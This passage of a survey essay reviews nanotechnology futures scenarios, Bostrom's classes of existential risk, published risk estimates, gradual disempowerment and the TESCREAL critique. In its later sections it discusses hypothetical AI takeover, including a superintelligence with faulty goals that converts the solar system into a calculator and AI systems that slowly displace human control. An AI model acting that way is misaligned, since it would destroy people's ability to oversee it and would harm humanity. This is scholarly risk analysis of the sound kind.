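- Japan, Europe and the United States keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. Commercial rivalry becomes military rivalry, and each side prepares to strike first.
- Researchers publish openly, the democracies cooperate, and they restrict what they sell to dictators.

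The paper called the first scenario absurd and expressed the hope that the second would prove absurd too. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) similarly told Joy that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer.

The story about the ban is persuasive partly because the ban comes so late, when the hard scientific work is over and a small secret group can finish the rest. A ban in 2000 would have left any secret project with decades of research to do alone. But nobody knew in 2000 which research would lead to assemblers, so an effective ban would have had to cover much useful chemistry and biology. Neither a ban nor regulation has been tested, because nobody has built an assembler.

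### Hanson's five economic scenarios

Most of these writers assumed that the full assembler would be built. Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, asked what would happen if only part of the vision came true. He thought that economists should not take sides in the technical dispute, and that conservative scenarios were more likely but radical ones would matter more if they happened. He therefore began with the most conservative scenario and added one assumption at a time.

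| Scenario | Assumption it adds | Main economic effects |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them | Better products, such as smaller computers and sensors |
| General plants | General-purpose plants replace most specialised ones | More varied products, faster redesign and production closer to customers |
| Local production | Small plants in or near homes make most goods | Very low transport and labour costs, hobbyist designers and stolen designs |
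| Over-capacity | Plants are so fast and cheap that they usually stand idle | Design, marketing and regulation make up most of the cost, as with software |
| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | A large and sudden advantage for the first company or army to have one |

Hanson modelled the second step, general-purpose factories, on the computer. Specialised signal processors were faster and used less energy, but general-purpose computers replaced most of them because mass production made computers cheap and programming one was easier than designing a new device. A general-purpose factory would likewise have to overcome disadvantages in speed, energy and materials.

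He expected local production to make the consumer economy resemble cable television. Sellers might offer a few "lifestyle packages", each costing most of a household's income and letting the household make any clothes, furniture or food from a large catalogue. Whoever owned the technical standards for home factories would be as powerful as Microsoft and Intel were in personal computers.

All the military scenarios depend on the last step, self-copying. Hanson's analysis suggests that the advantage it gives would vary greatly, depending on equipment's share of production costs just beforehand. If factory equipment accounts for half the cost of a product, a company that suddenly gets its equipment almost free can cut its costs nearly in half. But if cheap home factories already stand idle most of the time, equipment might account for only 2% of the cost, and self-copying would save almost nothing.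 A world that went through the earlier steps first would therefore be safer from a sudden economic upset. It could still face a military one, because an army may want far more factories than consumers do.

The five steps need not happen in this order. Self-reproduction is one possible route to over-capacity, and general or local plants don't require atomic precision. Home 3D printers, for example, build objects from melted plastic.

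### Eight storylines for 2022

In 2007 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology recruited more than 50 people from six continents to write scenarios, including Phoenix, the futurist Jamais Cascio and Margaret Kosal, a specialist in security policy. They worked for several months in "virtual workshops", using teleconferences, online chat and shared documents. The organisers gave them only one guideline, that nanofactories should arrive no later than 2022. According to the centre's press release, reproduced in ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution*, some experts thought this might happen as early as 2020.

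The groups produced eight storylines, which the news site Nanowerk published that December.

| Storyline | How it begins |
|---|---|
| Secret Military Development | A new tool overshadows the war on terror after the 2008 American election |
| Positive Expectations | Hobbyists build machines that print simple goods at home |
| Negative Drivers | As "a story of death and redemption in three acts" |
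| Presidential Commission | An official inquiry in 2019 explains how a crisis arose |
| And Not a Drop to Drink | Singapore and Malaysia cannot agree on the price of water |
| A Goal Postponed | Scientists slowly come to accept molecular manufacturing |
| Newshound | A notebook covers the years from 2013 to 2018 |
| Breaking the Fever | Global warming proves much worse than the models predicted |

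Like Vinge's scenarios, these were planning aids, not predictions. The centre hoped readers would compare them and look for responses that would work in several of them, since a policy that succeeds in one future may be dangerous in another.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Positive Expectations* begins in 2008 with RepRap, a real project to build a 3D printer that could make many of its own parts. Printer prices fall to a few hundred dollars, and an open standard in 2011 lets users combine parts from different designs. Home "fabbers" soon compete with factories. In 2013 a start-up publishes a design for inefficient but very cheap homemade solar cells. Doctors treat Alzheimer's disease and then cancer with tiny remote-controlled devices, and in 2018 China begins to build roads that collect solar power. One disappointed futurist finds the arrival of nanofactories "a little boring"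 because people are already so used to similar machines.

The beginning of this story was accurate. RepRap released its first printer around that date, and home printers did eventually cost a few hundred dollars. But they remained tools for hobbyists, schools and designers, because a large factory can still make most plastic goods better and more cheaply. Solar cells also became very cheap, but through mass production in huge Chinese factories, the opposite of the reason given in the story. China opened a solar road in December 2017, but it was only a test section about a kilometre long. The writers predicted what people would try to make better than they predicted who could make it cheaply. In Hanson's terms, the second and third steps never happened for most goods.

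The same group's *Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing* is a fictional report dated August 2019, when countries are struggling for control of nanomanufacturing. The commission blames a combination of three causes. First, private groups advance faster than governments expect, and Zyvex announces a breakthrough in 2015. Second, Russia seeks military nanotechnology and deploys a swarm of tiny surveillance devices in 2013, although the CIA later concludes that the Russian programme is mostly propaganda. Third, American policy holds back research. In 2012 a study attributes 5,200 deaths to nanoparticles in a flu treatment, and the public demands strict rules. The government applies them to nanomanufacturing, which has little in common with nanoparticles, and almost stops funding research for five years. It announces a "NanoManhattan Project" in 2018, but the project still lacks full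 funding in August 2019. That month, the commission hears that a private group will make a major announcement in September, apparently about a nanofactory.

Some of the political details were good guesses. Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012, and Russia's state nanotechnology company, founded in 2007, achieved much less than its sponsors had promised. But the central events, a nanoparticle disaster and a gap in American funding, did not happen. The American government continued to spend more than a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology. In the scenario, the commission unanimously considers the funding gap critical, but steady funding did not produce a nanofactory either, largely because the money went to materials, electronics and medicine.

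Comparing the two stories shows how the centre's method could work. Free sharing of designs helps society adjust in *Positive Expectations*, but leaked Zyvex designs add to the tension between countries in the commission's story. A planner should therefore hesitate to recommend complete openness. Separate rules for nanoparticles and nanofactories would help in the commission's story and do no harm in *Positive Expectations*, so a planner could recommend them.

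However, the 2022 guideline required all eight groups to assume that nanofactories would arrive, which did not happen. None of their storylines could therefore be used to test whether a policy would still make sense without nanofactories. Vinge's three cases of 1998 were much vaguer, but one covered the possibility that the expected event would never happen.

### Feasibility and the missed dates

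Smalley, the chemist who denied that non-biological assemblers were possible, made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that an assembler would have to control every atom near the reaction site to control a chemical reaction, and there is no room for so many manipulators. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that atoms would bond to the manipulator and would not release in the right place.

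Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers, because they would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react through ordinary chemistry, as enzymes do. When the two debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley argued that enzymes work in water and make the materials of living things, so machines like them could not produce steel or computer chips. Machines that worked without water, he said, would need chemistry that nobody had demonstrated. Drexler answered that his factories would use dry chemistry, with mechanical devices guiding the molecules.

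The best evidence for Drexler is the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions. It proves that a programmable molecular machine can work, but it makes only chains of amino acids, whereas Drexler's assembler was supposed to make almost anything. Smalley's second objection is too strong as a general rule. In 2003 a Japanese team used a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back by mechanical force alone. This shows that a tip can let go of an atom, but not that billions of tips could do so quickly and with very few errors. A National Research Council study in 2006 concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and called for experiments.

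The expected dates have passed. *Unbounding the Future* set its scenarios roughly ten to twenty years after 1991. Drexler predicted the assembler for 2015 and Merkle for 2020, and Joy thought the breakthrough likely by about 2020. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, stated that atomically precise manufacturing, the newer name for the idea, did not exist and might not be feasible. Kosal, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, reports that a new class of weapons that would change the balance of power "remains to be realized".

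Nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler or a nanofactory as of late 2026. The nearest equipment works on surfaces and is very slow. In 2022 Zyvex's successor, Zyvex Labs, began selling a machine that uses a microscope tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, mainly for making quantum devices. Even a tool that placed one atom every second without a mistake would need 32 years to build a single billion-atom assembler, which Drexler expected to copy itself in 17 minutes.

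The missed dates show that the forecasts were wrong, but they are weaker evidence that assemblers are impossible. Umbrello and Baum note that nanotechnology researchers turned to more modest goals that they could reach sooner. In 1997, Gubrud estimated that a serious project would cost billions of dollars, and said that nobody was racing to develop assemblers or close to having one. No government or company is known to have spent close to that much on building one. The lack of a result from a small effort is little evidence of what a large one would achieve, although experts' reluctance to try suggests that most of them thought it would fail.

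### Which technology comes first

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom said it was an open question whether superintelligence or nanotechnology would come first, but that either would fairly soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to quickly work out how to build assemblers, and assemblers should make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain. Researchers could then train neural networks or evolve programs on this hardware until one became intelligent, which Bostrom thought might take only a few years. Alternatively, they could upload outstanding people and run them at high speed. He acknowledged that superintelligence would be delayed if both the software and uploading proved too hard.

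Many of the dangers depend on whether nanotechnology or superintelligence comes first. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive an arms race without help from superhuman minds, which is why Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI. If superintelligence came first, the main question would be what its goals were, and assemblers would be one of its tools. Bostrom thought that without nanotechnology, superintelligence could still transform the world very quickly but could not turn the Earth into a giant computer within days.

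AI is now far ahead of nanotechnology, and ordinary chip factories supplied its hardware. This allows a test of one part of Bostrom's argument, his guess that intelligent software would follow adequate hardware within a few years. The fastest supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in about 2005, but neural networks could not hold a convincing general conversation until nearly two decades later. Either the brain does much more computing than Moravec thought, or good software took far longer than a few years. In both cases, assemblers in 2005 would probably have sped up AI without immediately producing a superintelligence. Umbrello and Baum count atomically precise manufacturing's effect on AI among the technology's likely harms.

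The other half of the argument, that superintelligence would lead to nanotechnology, is still untested, but AI has already removed one of the obstacles that Drexler described. In 1986, Drexler proposed designing protein machines as a first step toward assemblers. He admitted that biochemists could not predict how a long protein chain would fold, but thought engineers might avoid the problem by designing chains that folded predictably. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, and other AI systems now design new proteins that work in the laboratory. Six years after AlphaFold 2, researchers have used these tools to make new enzymes and possible drugs, but not an assembler.

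Nanotechnology might not follow superintelligence immediately, partly because somebody still has to make and test each design. Suppose developing a nanofactory requires 1,000 experiments, each of which takes a day and depends on the result of the previous one. The experiments would take nearly three years, however quickly an AI thinks. If the AI could replace nine tenths of them with accurate simulations, the rest would take 100 days. How soon nanotechnology would follow superintelligence therefore depends largely on how much chemistry a superintelligence could work out without experiments.

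## Bostrom's classes of bad outcome

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes both nanotechnology and superintelligence. He sorted disasters by what humanity would lose, so wars, machines, governments and asteroids could all go on one list. Most of the other lists sort futures by how they come about.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people are at risk), its intensity (how badly each of them would suffer) and its probability. A risk is "endurable" if people could recover from the damage or cope with it. It is "terminal" if it would kill them or, like a life sentence in prison, permanently take away most of their chance of the life they want.

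| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defines it as one where the bad outcome would either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition excludes horrific but endurable events, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from them.

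For Bostrom, a disaster can count as an existential risk even if it was never physically possible, because people can only act on what they know. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but they weren't certain of this at the time, so Bostrom considered the test the first existential risk that people had created.

### The four classes

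Bostrom took the names of his classes from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. Three of the classes refer to posthumanity, a society of beings we might become, with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

| Class | Definition | Main entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered disease |
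| Crunch | Human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress, "dysgenic" pressures, technological arrest |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but as "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable" | Takeover by an upload, flawed superintelligence, a repressive world regime |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses all or nearly all of what we value | Evolution that erodes our values, conquest by aliens |

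Each class also has an entry for something unforeseen. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be a bang. One that destroyed civilisation but left survivors could lead to a crunch, because earlier generations might have used up the coal, oil and ores that were easiest to reach.

### The ranking and how it changed

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and offered the order as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first because a destructive replicator seemed considerably easier to build than a defence against it, and its makers would need no rare materials or large factories. Nuclear war came second, followed by the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and whoever runs it switches it off.

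Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth on Bostrom's list of bangs. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Engineered disease was fifth and gray goo sixth. The list ended with unforeseen disasters, physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming. Bostrom thought a crunch was much less likely than a bang, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability.

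Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the combined probability of all four classes below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion. He gave no time frame, so we cannot compare his figure directly with estimates for a single century.

Bostrom discussed ways to check such a figure. The direct way is to estimate the probability of each disaster and add them up. An indirect way is to ask why we see no sign of other civilisations. Perhaps nearly all of them destroy themselves soon after they develop advanced technology. But the step that few get past could also be in our past, for example the origin of the first self-copying molecules, so Bostrom thought we could infer little from the lack of signs. Finding life that had evolved independently on another planet would be bad news, in his view, because it would suggest that the early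 steps are easy and the dangerous one is still ahead.

Later estimates ranked AI higher as a risk and nanotechnology lower. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median guesses of people at a conference in Oxford that July. Ord gave his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020).

| Danger | Place among the bangs, 2002 | Chance of extinction by 2100, 2008 survey | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years, *The Precipice* |
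|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 1 | 5% | Part of a shared 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Superintelligent AI | 4 | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered disease | 5 | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Nanotechnology accident | 6 | 0.5% | Part of the same 1 in 50 |
| Natural disease | 9 | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks | No rank | 19% | 1 in 6 |

The people surveyed in 2008 put the chance that AI would kill at least a billion people at 5%, the same as the chance that it would kill everyone. For engineered diseases, the two figures were 10% and 2%. They apparently expected a superintelligent AI disaster to leave no survivors, but thought most of humanity might survive even a terrible epidemic.

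Ord gives a combined estimate of 1 in 50 for the existential risk from nanotechnology, dystopias, aliens, radical scientific experiments and microbes brought back from other planets. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, points out that he must consider at least some of these five much more dangerous than nuclear war. Nanotechnology may be one of them, so concern about it may have fallen less than it seems. Bostrom (2009) still named it with biotechnology and superintelligence as a source of the century's most severe risks. About four years after his book, Ord revisited four of the biggest risks in *The Precipice Revisited* and chose climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI.

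The obvious explanation for the difference between the two rankings is that AI advanced quickly and nobody built an assembler, but the rankings also measure different things. Bostrom ranked superintelligence fourth only as a cause of extinction, and he listed its other failures among the shrieks. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI can include both. AI was therefore probably a bigger part of Bostrom's worries in 2002 than its fourth place suggests.

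People agree more about how to rank the risks than about how likely each one is. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) describes a tournament in which 169 forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. They disagreed most about AI. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions, was 0.38%. Both groups ranked AI above nuclear war and engineered disease, but neither moved far towards the other's estimate.

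### Cases that fit badly

Bostrom's flawed superintelligence falls into two classes. It is a bang if it kills everyone and a shriek if it takes over with faulty goals. The machine that turns the solar system into a calculator does both. Strictly, it may not cause a bang, because a bang requires the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, and the machine is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) considers defining extinction as the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. A machine with no feelings would then not count as a survivor, but it may be impossible to tell whether a machine has any.

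A bad world government can also cause a crunch, if it stops its subjects from becoming posthuman, or a shriek, if it lets them live for a thousand years with enhanced minds but only according to its own narrow religion.

Bostrom compares a future with the best that was possible, so even a comfortable world where nobody is unhappy can involve an enormous loss and count as a disaster. If Vinge's peaceful Golden Age lasted but never became posthuman, it would be a crunch, in the same class as a permanent return to the Stone Age. Bostrom accepted this consequence, writing that without technology our chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil, because failing to develop is itself one.

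Bostrom recognised that whether an outcome counts as a shriek depends on what is considered desirable, a question he did not try to settle. If a good future has to include most of the people alive now, a smooth, safe transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost all of them would have died before it happened. On this view, the 150,000 deaths that occurred each day in 2002 were already part of an existential disaster. To someone who cares equally about people born later, the same transition would be a complete success.

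### The classes of 2013

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom replaced posthumanity with technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could achieve. He defined four new classes:

- **Human extinction.** Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
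- **Flawed realisation.** Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed.
- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them.

In this scheme, "humanity" means all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a machine that kills everyone and then masters nature falls only under flawed realisation.

Extinction also no longer has to be sudden. The slow extinction of ordinary human beings fit none of the 2002 classes, because a bang had to be fairly quick, a crunch required survivors, and shrieks and whimpers required posthumans. Permanent stagnation includes repeated collapse and recovery, so Vinge's Wheel of Time clearly belongs there. People can judge whether a society has reached technological maturity without agreeing on what makes life good, though they still need to agree on that to call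 the result flawed.

The Golden Age still counts as a disaster under the new scheme, as a case of permanent stagnation, but Bostrom defended this verdict better in the 2013 paper. He argued that we may not yet know which outcomes would be best, so we should preserve our ability to recognise and pursue them later. A world that can never develop further has lost that ability, even if its people are right to be content.

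### Losing what we value by degrees

The whimper that worried Bostrom most begins with competition among uploads and AIs, which could evolve far faster than people because they could copy themselves almost instantly. Some would spend part of their resources on what he called hobbies, things that we value but that bring no economic return, while others would put everything into growth.

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests all its income and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its income on hobbies and grows by 9%. After 100 years, the hobbyists are more than 5,000 times as rich as they were, but their share of all wealth has fallen from 50% to 29%. After 500 years it is about 1%. If everyone respects property rights, the hobbyists lose only in relative terms. If not, the other group can take the hobbyists' wealth, and the hobbyists may die out.

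A tax on the growth-minded group could close the gap. But a society that imposed it would fall behind any society that didn't, so Bostrom thought a singleton might be the only reliable remedy. He also warned that a whimper might take a very long time, but people might be able to prevent it only before the race began.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar process that starts with present-day companies and governments. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output.

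If AI did the work, most people would lose the wages that give them influence as consumers. Companies that kept close human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Each change would make the others harder to resist, since companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by the machines.

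Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute losses. In the milder case, people remain wealthy, but nearly all economic activity serves ends unrelated to them. In the worse case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot meet their basic needs.

Gradual disempowerment is not a whimper by Bostrom's 2002 definitions, because it does not require a posthuman civilisation to arise first. His remedy, a world government, also looks weaker here. It could stop the competition between states, but if it no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes, it might have little reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

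Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in the scenario only make things worse, but in practice people have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them. Jedlička expects major conflict even before advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they believe is coming, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

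Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. A strike, for example, has little force if the employer can replace the strikers with machines. Jedlička's point about anticipation partly answers this, because employers still need the workers if they act early. But workers would have to win in most of the leading economies, or the work would move elsewhere. Opposition therefore seems more likely to disrupt the process than to stop it.

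Gradual loss of control is also hard to find in the rankings. Ord mentions a slow slide into a future controlled by AI, but according to the forum post on his estimates, it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes it.

### The objection from values

The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru object that the idea of existential risk has transhumanist values built into it. In Sirius's interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres traces the notion of humanity's "potential" to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which was concerned with the transition to a posthuman civilisation. Torres considers this notion central to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

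Torres and Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of related movements, from transhumanism to longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, they trace the values behind much of the effort to build human-level AI to Anglo-American eugenics. Globaia reports that part of their evidence is the entry for "dysgenic pressures" in Bostrom's list, the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. Bostrom argued against worrying about this because intelligence scores had been rising for a century and evolution was too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. But the entry still treats a less "brainy" humanity as a disaster comparable to the collapse of civilisation, which supports Torres and Gebru's objection.

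The definition also has practical consequences because Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. In its 2002 form, the rule gives people as much reason to prevent a permanent ban on human enhancement as to prevent extinction. Bostrom thought preventing existential disaster could justify a pre-emptive attack on another country in an extreme case involving nanotechnology. He also wrote that even the world wars were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. Torres used the phrase in the title of a short book against longtermism.

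Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, accepts many criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer versions of the idea escape them. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without mentioning posthumans. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, another forum post, says that longtermists need not believe in transhumanism, space settlement or total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being). Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether a label that covers so many beliefs explains anything.

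The reply works for Ord's definition but not for Bostrom's 2002 definition, which mentions posthumanity in three of its four classes. Bostrom dropped the word from his 2013 classes, but he still wrote in that paper that permanently ruling out any radical change in human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

Even Ord's wording leaves people to decide what humanity has the potential for. A transhumanist and someone who thinks ordinary human life is good enough could both accept his definition and still disagree about whether the Golden Age was a catastrophe. Greaves shows that extinction is disputed as well. Under ethical theories that count only harm to particular people, or that give much more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness, an early end to humanity may not be an enormous loss. People who hold such views might still consider a permanent worldwide tyranny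 an existential catastrophe. A neutral definition therefore lets people with different values discuss the same dangers, even if they disagree about which outcomes count.

### Why good stories mislead

Bostrom warned that fiction distorts people's judgement of which disasters are likely, an effect he called good-story bias. Most of what people see and read about the future is entertainment, so futures that make good stories come to seem familiar and realistic. He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity went extinct without warning and nobody replaced it. He thought this might be much more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots, but that it would be less entertaining to watch. He considered extinction in a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability extremely unlikely.

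Bostrom advised raising one's estimate of boring disasters and lowering that of dramatic ones. This advice applies to gradual disempowerment, which has no villain or decisive battle. It also applies to the writers in this circle, several of whom were novelists. But the correction should be only as large as fiction's influence on the original estimate, and a dull scenario can still be very unlikely for other reasons.

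Detail can mislead in a similar way. A story about a leaked design, a Russian military programme and a failed government commission may feel more convincing than the bare claim that nanotechnology will cause a crisis, but it must be less probable because every added event also has to happen.
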